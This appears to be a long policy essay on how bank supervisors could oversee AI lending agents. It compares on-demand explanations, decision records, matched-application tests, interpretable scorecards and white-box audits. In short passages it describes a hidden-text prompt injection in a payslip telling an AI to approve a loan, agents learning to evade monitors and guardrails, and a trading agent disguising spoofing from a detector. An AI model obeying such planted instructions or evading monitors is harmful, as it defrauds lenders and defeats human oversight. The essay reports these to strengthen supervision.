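Before releasing the decision, the software checks that the packet has valid signatures and matches the log. It also checks that the agent's actions agree closely enough with its plan and that the measured gap between groups is within a limit. If any check fails, the software alerts a human and rolls the process back.

The loan refusal would probably pass. Suppose the agent planned to compare the debt ratio with the policy and refuse if the ratio was too high. The log shows that it retrieved the documents and refused, which agrees with the plan even if the missed payment made the difference. The paper's example packet also has no field for the model version, which the bank needs for its reruns. Raza and colleagues have not built the packet or tried it with users, and leave both to future work.

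Some experimental evidence supports building explanations from logs. The method in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns an agent's log into a structured report, then uses that report to write an explanation for the user. Human raters and language models judged the structured reports substantially more faithful to the log than reports from a language model that was simply asked to write one. This favours fixed fields over free-form answers. But the log of the loan decision shows what the agent did and wrote, not necessarily what caused the refusal, so a report could match the log perfectly and still give the wrong reason.

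The framework of Kurshan and colleagues has four layers. Monitors beside each model can intervene within milliseconds. Each firm combines the data from its monitors and enforces its own policies. Regulators run software that looks for patterns across firms. Independent auditors provide a further check. Regulators could query a firm's software through a standard interface and send it compulsory updates, such as a new limit on bias.

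Kurshan and colleagues use the example of spoofing, which means placing orders one does not intend to carry out, to move a price. In earlier simulations, including work by Byrd, a trading agent whose only goal was profit learned to spoof by itself, and another model learned to disguise spoofing as ordinary market making. When researchers trained a detector against that second model, it eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. Kurshan and colleagues would place such detectors beside individual models, at the firm (to catch agents that spoof together) and at the regulator (to catch patterns across firms and alert human investigators). In their abstract, they say the case study shows the layers quarantining harmful behaviour in real time. But the simulations tested individual detectors and training methods, and they don't report testing the four layers together. In the loan example,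 such a system might alert the supervisor to a sudden rise in the bank's refusals, but it would not explain why the bank refused this applicant.

In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) built and tested a tool that uses their extension of OSCAL, a NIST format for security controls that the US government requires in its authorisation programme for cloud services. A compliance officer writes a rule in the extended format, such as a limit on the disparity between age groups, and open-source software checks the rule during training and records the result. They tried it on a credit-scoring model and on a system that outlines anatomical structures in CT scans. The credit data failed the age rule, with a ratio of 0.286 where the rule required more than 0.50, and the software opened an item for someone to fix the problem.

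This evidence covers a model and its data, not single decisions, and neither system was a language model. The lead author also founded the company that maintains the software. Still, it is the nearest thing here to working standard fields that a regulator's software could read.

Some related proposals focus on users. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, analysed 22 agentic systems and suggest regulating what users can see and control, for instance by requiring that they can edit an agent's memory. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, want explanations that help users prevent an agent's mistakes or correct them afterwards. A bank supervisor needs something else, because the applicant affected by the refusal was not the agent's user.

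### One query about the refused loan

None of these designs describes a full exchange between a supervisor and an AI agent. A query about the refused loan that combines parts of several designs might go as follows.

The supervisor's software sends the bank's interface the application number, the legal basis for the request and questions chosen from a fixed list. In this case, the questions are what caused the decision, which rules it satisfies and what would have reversed it. The interface checks the supervisor's digital certificate.

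Next, the interface must identify which decision the supervisor means. The agent fetched a credit report, refused the loan, sent a letter and closed the file without passing it to an underwriter. The interface lists these decisions, and the supervisor picks the refusal.

The bank's record store then retrieves everything it saved about the refusal, including the full text the model received, the model version and the tool calls. For each document, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character) and compares it with the hash it stored at the time of the decision.

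Three components then contribute to the explanation. A rule checker, which is an ordinary program, compares the application with the lending policy. The language model receives the record and a request to explain the refusal. An explanation component of the kind Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed reruns the file with details changed. The reply keeps their results in separate fields:

| Field | Reply about the refused loan | Component that fills it |
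|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refusal of the loan, with date and time | Record store |
| Inputs | Application form, credit report and lending policy as the model received them, each with its hash | Record store |
| Model version | Exact version and settings of the language model | Record store, with data from the provider |
| Actions | Fetched the credit report, recorded the refusal, sent the letter, closed the file | Record store |
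| Human approvals | None | Record store |
| Rules applied | Debt ratio of 48% is above the limit of 45%; one missed payment is not grounds for refusal | Rule checker |
| Reasons stated at the time | Debt ratio above the limit | Language model in the original run, copied from the log |
| Reasons stated on request | Debt ratio above the limit | Language model in a new run |
| Tested causes | Without the missed payment, 90 approvals in 100 runs; with a debt ratio of 40%, refusals in almost every run | Explanation component |
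| Confidence | 97 refusals in 100 runs of the unchanged file | Explanation component |
| Signature | The bank's digital signature and the time of the reply | Interface |

The interface signs the reply with a cryptographic key that only the bank holds. The signature shows that the reply came from the bank and that nobody has changed it since, but the bank can still sign a false statement.

The language model fills only the two fields for stated reasons, and the reply would still be useful if both were blank. This matters because it is doubtful that the model has any special knowledge of why it refused. The label "rules applied" is also a little misleading, since the rule checker shows only that the refusal was consistent with the policy, not that the agent applied it. The confidence field gives the share of reruns that end in a refusal, which is a measurement, whereas asking the model how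 sure it was would only have produced more generated text.

The middle of the table shows the main benefit of the format. The stated reason is the debt ratio, while the tested causes point to the missed payment. In a letter, the bank could have mentioned only the debt ratio without saying anything false. Here the supervisor sees both and knows to ask why they differ.

The supervisor might ask how old the missed payment would have to be before the agent disregarded it. The explanation component tries progressively earlier dates for the payment and finds that approvals become common once it is 18 months old, which is information the applicant could use. If the supervisor instead asks whether the applicant's ethnicity influenced the decision through her postcode, the bank may be unable to answer because it has never recorded its customers' ethnicity.

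### Does it matter who sends the reply?

Nobody at the bank writes or edits the answer in this exchange, so employees can't leave out the awkward reruns. But the bank can still shape the reply, because it chose what to log, wrote the agent's instructions and set up the interface. It could, for example, instruct the model always to cite the lending policy.

It also complicates responsibility. Under the EU AI Act, an operator that answers a national authority's request with incorrect information risks a fine. If the reply comes straight from the agent, the bank might argue that it never made the statement. Treating every signed reply as the bank's own would address this, but a bank that is liable for each reply will want its employees to read it first, so they would again be involved in answering.

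One compromise would be to send the reply to the supervisor automatically and give the bank a few days to comment on it but not alter it. The supervisor would then have the unedited reply, and the bank could point out errors before anyone relied on it.

### What a supervisor would gain

If forty banks reported their decisions in the same fields, a supervisor could count how often a missed payment decided the outcome at each bank, which is hard to do with forty differently worded letters. Standard fields would also reduce duplicate work, since, as Cilla Ugarte and colleagues point out, the EU AI Act, NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 each describe similar duties in their own terms and call for separate documentation.

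A standard would have to specify how to calculate each field as well as what to call it, or two banks could report different numbers for the same conduct. In their credit test, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes their limit of 0.80. But they also report positive rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which give a ratio of 0.787 and would fail. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

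Speed matters most while the agent is still deciding applications. If it wrongly refuses everyone with one missed payment, it will refuse more people during each week that the supervisor and the bank spend corresponding. A supervisor who can query the agent quickly may also get the evidence before the provider replaces the model. Speed matters little for a single old refusal by an agent that the bank no longer uses.

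Scale is a stronger argument for a standard interface. An examiner has time to read only a small sample of files, whereas software could check the record of every refusal that year and flag those where the stated reason differs from the cause found by testing. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues expect that regulators could process compliance evidence automatically in this way once official guidance recognises a format. In a comment on the website of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Certavixx Technologies argues that without a standard, time-stamped record, supervisors cannot readily test whether a firm's stated controls were working when it took a particular decision.

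A structured account could also help the applicant contest the refusal. Suppose the missed payment belonged to someone else with the same name. The inputs field would contain the error, but possibly among dozens of correct entries, so with a record alone she would find it only if she already suspected it. She could use the tested causes to identify which entry to check.

Perhaps the best argument for a standard interface is that it would change how companies build their systems. AI systems store nothing about their decisions by default, so, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, they must be designed in advance to provide explanations. A bank that knows it will have to report the model version has a reason to demand a contract that guarantees access to that version. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that a requirement for the user interface forces changes in the underlying system.

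The incentive depends on what happens when a field is blank. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party that could have supplied missing information, or hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping. A supervisor could likewise treat a missing model version as a failing in its own right. Banks might then train their systems to fill in every field convincingly, so the incentive is useful only if someone checks the replies.

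Firms seem to want some of this for themselves. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and about 76% rated audit trails that trace an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, an AI governance company. An executive who wants an audit trail for internal use may not want to open it to a supervisor, but much of the engineering would be the same.

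### What it would cost

Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that society cannot demand an explanation for everything. Requiring a toaster to explain why the bread is ready, for example, might keep a useful product off the market. They find that people generally expect an explanation if the decision affects somebody else, if it would be useful to know that it was wrong, and if there is some reason to suspect an error. The refused loan clearly meets the first two conditions, but less clearly the third, because the policy justified the refusal and nothing looked wrong until the bank did its reruns. A supervisor who could ask only about suspicious decisions would have missed this one, which is a good reason to allow queries about random samples.

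Some fields take far more resources to produce than others. The record store has to save every decision, since nobody knows in advance which one the supervisor will ask about, but copying text takes little computing. Reruns take more. The reply above needed three sets of a hundred runs, so explaining the decision took 300 times as many runs as making it. That is manageable for one applicant, but 10,000 refusals would require three million runs, so a supervisor would sensibly collect the records of all refusals and request reruns for a sample. Somebody would also have to pay the provider to keep old model versions available, which could turn out to be the largest expense.

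Cilla Ugarte and colleagues argue that automation makes compliance cheaper because the software produces the evidence while the model trains. They cite research finding that automated compliance tools cut costs by 40–70%, but did not measure savings in their own tests. Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was little data on what explanations would cost, and worried that the engineering would be a heavier burden for smaller companies. A small bank would probably have to buy the interface from a vendor.

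They also warned that an explanation requirement could lead companies to choose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain. For loans, they thought society might accept slightly less accuracy in return for a way to verify that a system does not discriminate. An interface for an existing agent mostly avoids this trade-off, since it leaves the model unchanged. A bank might still switch to a simpler model if its agent's replies kept revealing causes the bank could not defend.

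### Trade secrets and privacy

Banks and providers may object that explanations would disclose how their systems work. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reply that tests like the bank's reruns can be run without examining the system's internal workings. The tested causes in the table reveal nothing about the model's weights or training data.

The replies reveal something about the bank's lending practice. One reply shows that a missed payment matters, and a thousand might let a competitor work out much of how the bank selects its customers. This is a serious objection to publishing the replies, but a weak objection to giving them to a supervisor, who can already examine the bank's loan files. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach when it left disputes over trade secrets to an authority or court. Raza and colleagues also propose giving different readers different views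 of the same record, so the applicant could receive the tested causes without the bank's full instructions to the agent.

Privacy is harder to protect. Kurshan and colleagues would send regulators only totals, using techniques that hide individual customers in the data. Totals can show trends, but an explanation of one refusal has to be about one person. An interface that can return any customer's credit report on request is also an attractive target for criminals. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on P7001 that transparency conflicts with security and privacy, and want a system's level of transparency to be based on a risk assessment. For the bank, this could mean letting only the supervisor's staff open individual files and logging every query they make.

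Testing for discrimination requires even more sensitive data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a system can infer characteristics such as age or gender from shopping habits, so removing them from the inputs does not prevent it from using them. To detect this, the bank needs to know those characteristics. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would let companies collect them, provided they are used only to test the system. To answer the supervisor's question about ethnicity, a bank would therefore have to start asking customers for information that many would prefer it not to have.

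## The case for relying on records and tests

Supporters of supervision by records and tests would not treat the reasons stated in the sample reply as evidence. They would ask the three questions that Mills (2026) set out for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in *AI and the future of retail financial services*: what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result. Mills expects the answers to help resolve individual complaints and, taken together, to reveal patterns across the market.

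The bank can answer all three questions without asking the model. Its log shows what the agent did and the outcome of the application, and its internal approvals should show who let the agent decide alone.

### Why stated reasons might not count as evidence

Reed and colleagues found that UK rules for online platforms, data protection law, UK financial regulation and the EU AI Act all assume that firms can give reasons for their decisions and explain what went wrong after a failure. A bank can usually do this when a loan officer makes the decision, because it can ask her for her reasons and hold her accountable for them. If it asks a language model, it gets a plausible account that, according to Reed and colleagues, has no necessary connection with the truth. They support this broad claim with only one paper on chains of thought, which is weak evidence, but their argument doesn't need a claim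 that broad. If some of the model's accounts are false and the supervisor cannot tell which, a written reason cannot establish why the model refused a particular loan.

Supervisors investigate a failure largely to prevent the next one, and even a true reason for it may help them less than it seems. When a conventional program wrongly refuses someone, an engineer can find the faulty line and be confident that the program will refuse the next similar applicant too. Reed and colleagues point out that a single breach by an agent is weak evidence of whether the same agent, or a similar one, will do it again. A supervisor would learn more from a count over thousands of refusals.

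In theory, some rules apply whatever the reason for a failure. UK financial regulation, for example, requires firms to achieve certain outcomes for customers. In practice, Reed and colleagues note, regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, because even good governance only reduces risk. Supervisors therefore still have to ask why something went wrong, but they are asking mostly about the care the firm took and only partly about what the model computed.

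Microsoft helped fund this research. One of the main conclusions is that regulators should extend their rules to AI suppliers, which would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft, so the funding is not an obvious reason to discount the research.

### Watching the agent while it runs

Reed and colleagues want supervisors to spend less effort on reviewing individual outputs afterwards and more on observing systems in operation. Human reviewers would have real-time access to logs, test results and documentation, a clear way to escalate problems, and possibly the authority to suspend the system.

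Suppose the bank runs a small conventional program alongside its agent. The program holds back any refusal letter if the applicant's debt ratio is below 45% and the file contains no other ground for refusal under the policy. It would let through the refusal at 48%. But the bank's reruns suggest that the agent also refuses people with a ratio of 40% and one missed payment, and the program would hold those letters. Within days the bank would have many held letters, nearly all to people with a missed payment. It would have found the fault without asking the agent for a reason or looking inside the model, and it could then review the refusals the program let through.

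This works because the lending policy contains numbers that a simple program can check. The bank would need people or another AI system to monitor compliance with a duty to treat customers fairly, because that duty contains no such numbers.

Reed and colleagues also describe two ways monitoring can fail. Training may teach an agent to get around monitoring and guardrails if they keep it from reaching its goal. And a firm that monitors closely produces evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors can plausibly claim that it did not know. A bank without the monitoring program, for example, has no held letters to explain. Because some firms would be better off without monitoring, supervisors would have to require it.

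### Supervisors with AI systems of their own

Live monitoring produces far more data than human supervisors can read. Mills recommends that the FCA consider building an "agentic supervisory model", in which its own AI agents would sort firms' submissions, test evidence against the FCA's expectations and draft requests for information. Mills describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person uses AI as a tool, and at the highest, a person only observes while AI acts within set limits. The bank's lending agent is at the highest level. Mills would keep the FCA's agents at least one level lower, so that human supervisors still approve the agents' actions.

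Mills mainly argues that there are some harms no single firm can detect. If many banks use the same model and an update changes its behaviour slightly, each bank may see too small a change to act on. Suppose an update raises the refusal rate for applicants with one missed payment from 30% to 32%. At a bank with 500 such applications a month, chance alone typically moves the rate by about two percentage points, so the bank would not notice the rise. Across forty such banks, chance moves the combined rate by only about a third of a point, so the rise would stand out.

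The model would also let supervisory agents communicate with firms' agents. This resembles the direct questioning that supporters of explanation on demand want. The same channel could in principle carry either records or explanations. Mills leaves open whether this communication needs machine-readable data throughout or should develop case by case.

The recommendations do not bind the FCA, but it has started to act on some of them. *Agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the FCA now says it intends to become an "agentic regulator". One of its agents will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, using a billion rows of data a day. The FCA is also building AI tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028. Judging by these descriptions, the tools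 would look for warning signs in data rather than question a firm's AI system about its reasons. The FCA has also published examples of good and poor practice, which are not formal guidance. It expects firms to stress-test their AI systems and keep fallback options, and thinks too many are under-investing in oversight.

The Financial Stability Board published a consultation on AI in June 2026. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the consultation identifies six models of human oversight. In the most hands-on model, people approve everything before it takes effect. For example, at one large bank, an agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and analysts review every rule before using it.

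For agents in general, the FSB favours "human-in-command" oversight, in which people set an agent's limits but do not approve each decision. An agent can take hundreds of steps and go wrong at any of them, so approving every step soon becomes impractical. As the number of agents grows, the FSB expects other AI systems to monitor them and alert people when an agent drifts outside its limits. If the monitoring system is a language model, the reasons it gives for an alert are no more reliable than those the agent gives for its decisions, and someone still has to check the alert against the record.

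### What a decision record must hold

To establish what the agent did, an investigator needs the full text the model received at each step, including the bank's instructions. The record must also include everything the model generated, including failed tool calls and any drafts the software discarded.

A log entry that only summarizes a document can omit the detail that matters. Suppose an applicant hides a line of white text in a payslip, telling any AI system that reads it to approve the loan. A reviewer could find the attack if the log kept the payslip's full text, but not if it said only "payslip received". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites a benchmark with 1,054 similar attacks, in which an agent built on GPT-4 fell for about one in four. GPT-4 is an old model, so the rate for current agents may be quite different.

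A log of tool calls shows that the agent was able to close the file, but not that it had the authority to. The record should therefore also include the permission settings and lending policy in force that day, and the name of the person or committee that let the agent refuse loans on its own. For agents that act on behalf of consumers, Mills proposes mandates with a defined scope, limits and a way to revoke them, so that a firm can verify an agent's authority when the agent acts. A bank could issue the same kind of mandate to its own agent.

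To capture the result of a decision, the bank has to keep adding to the record afterward. It should note whether the letter arrived, whether the applicant complained and whether an employee later reversed the refusal. For approved loans, it can also record whether the borrower repaid. It never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it can find mistaken approvals in its records much more easily than mistaken refusals.

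The EU AI Act's logging rules let the bank decide whether to record most of this information, so a supervisor who wants it would have to specify it.

### Why a replay may not repeat the decision

With a complete record, an investigator can reconstruct the order of events. The investigator may also want to replay the decision by running the agent again from the same starting point to see whether it does the same thing.

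Random sampling makes replaying an agent's decision unreliable. If an agent makes 20 choices during a task and has a 95% chance of repeating each one, it will repeat the whole sequence in only about 36% of replays (0.95 to the power of 20). Many of the other runs may still end in a refusal, but through different choices. Saving the random numbers helps if the bank controls the software. Even then, servers that group requests differently can produce tiny rounding differences, and a single changed word can change the rest of the text.

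The model may also have changed since the refusal, because the provider replaced it or the bank rewrote its instructions. The data may have changed too. If the credit agency has corrected the missed payment on the applicant's report, a replay that fetches the new report tests a different file. The record therefore has to hold copies of the documents, not just links to them.

If the investigator leaves outside tools connected, the replay will order another credit report and send the applicant a second refusal letter. The usual solution is to disconnect the tools and give the model the replies saved from the original run. But this works only while the model makes the same requests as it did in that run. If it requests the applicant's bank statements, which the original run never did, there is no saved reply.

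In a replay, the agent may therefore approve what it originally refused even if the record is accurate, and a second refusal may have a different cause from the first. The record is still good evidence of what the agent did that day, whether or not anyone can reproduce the behavior.

### Which records are possible now

The bank can save the applications, tool calls and human approvals with ordinary technology, because they pass through its own software. It is harder to prove which model produced the output or that the record is complete.

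*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI systems in use, verifying facts about them and enforcing limits on them, by how ready they are. It finds that 15 are already based on technology that at least one major provider runs commercially. The rating covers only the underlying technology, so this does not mean that 15 finished supervisory tools exist. It also assumes that the deployer cooperates and that users have at most moderate technical capability.

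That assumption matters a great deal for records, because one of the threats Ansari lists is a deployer that lies about which model it is running. A cooperative bank could probably produce a useful decision record today, but a supervisor who distrusts the bank should not rely on the model version it reports. The company whose servers ran the model could confirm the version from its own records, and Ansari cites a proposal for computing providers to act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators. If the bank runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, no outside company has such records, and Ansari's ratings do not cover that case.

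The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed on five. One of the two disagreements was about monitoring a model's chain of thought, which the second rater considered less ready than Ansari did.

### Testing with matched applications

Records describe decisions the agent has already made. A supervisor can find out how it treats different people by testing it with pairs of applications that are identical except for one attribute. Investigators have long tested landlords and employers similarly, using pairs of applicants who differ in race.

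Suppose the supervisor suspects that the bank's agent penalises people from a poor neighbourhood. It writes 1,000 fictional applications and makes two copies of each, one with a postcode from a wealthy area and one with a postcode from the poor area. The bank runs all 2,000 through a copy of the agent whose tools return prepared credit reports and whose letters go nowhere. The results are:

| | Poor area: refused | Poor area: approved |
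|---|---|---|
| **Wealthy area: refused** | 270 | 30 |
| **Wealthy area: approved** | 90 | 610 |

The agent refuses 300 applications (30%) with the wealthy postcode and 360 (36%) with the poor one. It treats the two copies differently in 120 pairs. Some of these differences come from random sampling, since the agent might also decide two identical files differently. But if the postcode had no effect, each copy would be the one refused in about 60 of the 120 pairs. Instead, the agent refuses only the poor-postcode copy in 90 pairs and only the wealthy-postcode copy in 30, a split that would happen by chance less than once in a million tests.

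A smaller test could easily miss this. With 100 pairs and the same rates, the supervisor would expect about 12 split pairs, divided 9 to 3. Chance alone produces a division at least that uneven about one time in seven.

The supervisor now has strong evidence that the postcode matters, without having to ask the agent. But the test doesn't explain any particular refusal. The agent refused 360 applications with the poor postcode, and at the wealthy area's rate it would have refused about 300 of them. The postcode therefore accounts for a net 60 or so refusals, or one in six, and a real applicant from the poor area cannot tell whether it caused hers.

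The bank could narrow this down by running her file a hundred times with each postcode. If the agent refused her 97 times with each, the postcode probably had little effect. If it refused her 60 times with her own postcode and 40 times with the other, she would know her address had hurt her chances, but not whether it caused the original refusal.

Matched tests also reveal only the effects of factors that somebody thought to vary. A supervisor who changed only postcodes would not discover that the agent overreacts to missed payments. An average can hide opposite effects too, for instance if the poor postcode hurts renters and helps homeowners.

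Equal treatment also does not mean that the decisions are good, because an agent that refused everyone would pass every matched test. Reed and colleagues suggest, as an interim standard, that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, with people from the same profession judging. The bank could ask experienced underwriters to decide a sample of files without seeing the agent's decisions, then compare the two sets of decisions.

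The reruns of the refused applicant's own file, which pointed to the missed payment, use the same method as these tests, so supporters of records and tests have no reason to reject them. Part of the dispute is about labels, because Doshi-Velez and colleagues would call the results an explanation. The parties disagree in substance about whether the model's own account deserves any weight, and whether the bank must run such tests for anyone who asks or only for the samples a supervisor chooses.

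### What the records leave out

Supporters of explanations reply that records show a sequence of events, not why the model chose one option over another. Two agents could both receive an applicant's file, fetch her credit report and refuse the loan. Their logs could be identical even if one would have approved her at a debt ratio of 40% and the other refuses anyone with a missed payment. The chain of thought is often the only part of a log that gives reasons for the choice, but those who rely on records and tests don't accept it as evidence. Tests can reveal such differences between agents, but even an unreliable explanation might suggest what to test.

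The authorities that favour records still want explanations. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB's consultation recommends that explanations of agents trace intermediate steps and reasoning paths as well as final outputs. Mills writes that consumers will need to be able to understand and challenge AI-driven decisions. FOW (2026) reported in June that the FCA was discussing explainability, among other subjects, with firms.

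The other part of the reply is about what the bank owes the applicant. She wants to know whether the bank made a mistake about her, and telling her that the agent's refusal rates are normal and its log is complete doesn't answer that question. In the EU, she also has a legal right to an explanation.

A supporter of records could propose giving her a new decision by a human underwriter, who would give a reason and be answerable for it. But that reason would explain the new decision, not the refusal she asked about, so it would not reveal whether the agent was making the same mistake with other people. And if every refused applicant could ask for a new decision, the bank would lose much of what it saved by using the agent.

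## The case for models that can be inspected

Records and tests show what the bank's agent does, but not how the language model inside it works. Other researchers want to be able to examine the model itself. One proposal is to replace it with a model simple enough for people to read, and another is to keep the complex model and let auditors study its internal workings.

### Models that are their own explanation

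Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a complex model must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the model on every possible input, it could replace the model. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore recommends building a readable model from the start.

What makes a model readable depends on the field. For data in columns, such as income and age, Rudin often looks for a model with few terms, since people can handle only about seven things at once. One such model is a scoring system, which gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. With invented numbers, a card for the loan example might look like this:

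| Fact | Risk points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments above 45% of income | 5 | 5 |
| Debt payments from 35% to 45% of income | 2 | 0 |
| Each missed payment in the past 12 months | 2 | 2 |
| Credit history shorter than three years | 1 | 0 |
| Less than one year in current job | 1 | 0 |
| **Total (refuse at 5 or more)** | | **7** |

She has 7 points, so the bank refuses her the loan. Without the missed payment she would have 5, and the bank would still refuse. With a debt ratio of 40% she would have 4, and the bank would approve the loan despite the missed payment. The letter giving her debt ratio as the reason would now be true, and paying off her debts would get her the loan.

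A supervisor can also find problems in the card before anyone applies. Someone with a ratio of 40% and eight months in her job has 3 points and gets the loan, but one missed payment would add 2 points and she would be refused. The lending policy does not treat a single missed payment as grounds for refusal, so the supervisor might object to those 2 points.

An algorithm can choose the points from past loans. Rudin describes methods that look for the model with the lowest value of

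$$\text{share of past cases predicted wrongly} + \lambda \times \text{number of terms}$$

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, a further term has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. RiskSLIM, a method for scoring systems, uses a related formula and allows only whole-number points from −10 to 10. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, report that their own method needed 60% fewer rules on average than an existing tool, AutoScore, on classification tasks.

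Models with few inputs also reduce clerical mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms contain an error. The card above needs only four inputs, so about 4% of its forms would contain an error at the same rate.

### What it costs in accuracy

For data with meaningful columns, Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build and explain a black box that predicted defaults. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well on the contest data, and one that Rudin helped build won a prize. Rudin suspects this is common because many different models usually fit limited data about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes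 a simple one. That is a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that an accurate one exists for a given bank's data.

Many recent comparisons use AUC, which for loans is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and sometimes for pairs of inputs, had an average AUC of 0.9188. Two widely used black boxes, LightGBM and XGBoost, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. The EBM's lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets, and the averages imply that it was very slightly behind LightGBM on the 24 real ones. The more compact rule models that the paper introduces trailed by 0.006 to 0.014.

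*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found much the same in medicine. An EBM reached 0.8430 and the best alternative 0.8440. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while that alternative took about 19 minutes.

Older evidence on credit conflicts with this. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses as its baseline a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which ensembles (combinations of many models) consistently gained 3 to 5 points. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because "interpretable" covers models of very different power. In *XNNTab* (2025), which uses a different accuracy measure, logistic regression came close to XGBoost on some datasets but scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974 on another. On that same dataset, a single decision tree reached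 0.932, and XNNTab, a neural network with an interpretable design, reached 0.955. A bank can probably use an EBM with little loss of accuracy, but a scorecard that people can add up by hand may be less accurate by a point or more.

A black box also makes it harder to give reasons for a decision. On a scorecard, the points show how much each fact counted. In boosted-tree models such as XGBoost, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the leading reason for a refusal can therefore change with the group of applicants chosen for comparison. Two banks using the same model could send the same person different reasons without either making a mistake.

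Besides the proposed ban on unnecessary black boxes, Rudin suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule seems well worth adopting, since a supervisor would judge an accuracy gain of 0.1 points very differently from a gain of 5.

### Why a scorecard cannot replace the agent

A scorecard needs data in columns with fixed meanings, such as an applicant's debt ratio, but the bank's agent reads payslips, bank statements and letters. The 400th word of a letter has no fixed meaning from one applicant to the next. The agent also writes text and chooses its next step, which a scorecard can't do. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for raw data such as images and sound. Rudin's colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical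 parts of known species. It is roughly as accurate as an ordinary network, but it only picks a label from a fixed list.

The bank could divide the work so that the language model reads the documents and fills in the four inputs, the card produces the decision, and the model writes the letter. If the model misread a payslip, anyone could compare its figure with the document. For ordinary loans this is probably the best arrangement, though the bank would lose the agent's ability to consider things the card leaves out, such as a stay in hospital that explains the missed payment. The arrangement also would not explain the agent's other choices, such as closing the file without sending it to an underwriter.

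### Opening the language model to auditors

If the bank keeps the agent in charge of decisions, someone could still examine the inside of the language model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as in the bank's reruns. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access includes the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

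Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests depend too much on which inputs the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Many black-box explanations fail to identify causes reliably, and an adversary can exploit some explanation methods to make a harmful decision look innocent.

White-box access could give stronger evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might flatter users by matching their politics. Tests of the model's answers can only fail to find such flattery, but if no classifier can tell from its activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adapting to the user's politics. Likewise, an auditor could check whether an agent's activations reveal an applicant's ethnicity when it reads her file. If they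 do, the auditor would need a further test of whether the agent uses that information.

Outside-the-box access can show where a fault came from. If the provider had trained the agent on old decisions by loan officers who disliked missed payments, the training data would explain the agent's habit better than any single refusal could.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) favors black-box access, which it considers the minimum for an informative audit. The results of black-box testing reflect how the system would behave in practice, and this access carries fewer risks than stronger access. This is a good reason to start with reruns and matched applications, and to inspect the model when they leave a question unanswered.

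### Tracing an output through the model

The most detailed white-box method for explaining a single output is the attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each word. These parts consist of neurons that each do several unrelated jobs. The imitation has 30 million "features" instead, of which only a few are active at a time, and many of them correspond to one recognisable concept.
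2. They look at texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. They run one prompt through the model and the imitation. Where the two differ, they add an error term to make up the difference. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and hold them fixed.
4. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later feature and the output up or down. The features become the points of the graph, and the effects become its arrows.
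5. They remove the weak points and arrows. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output. Finally, researchers group features with related meanings by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin".

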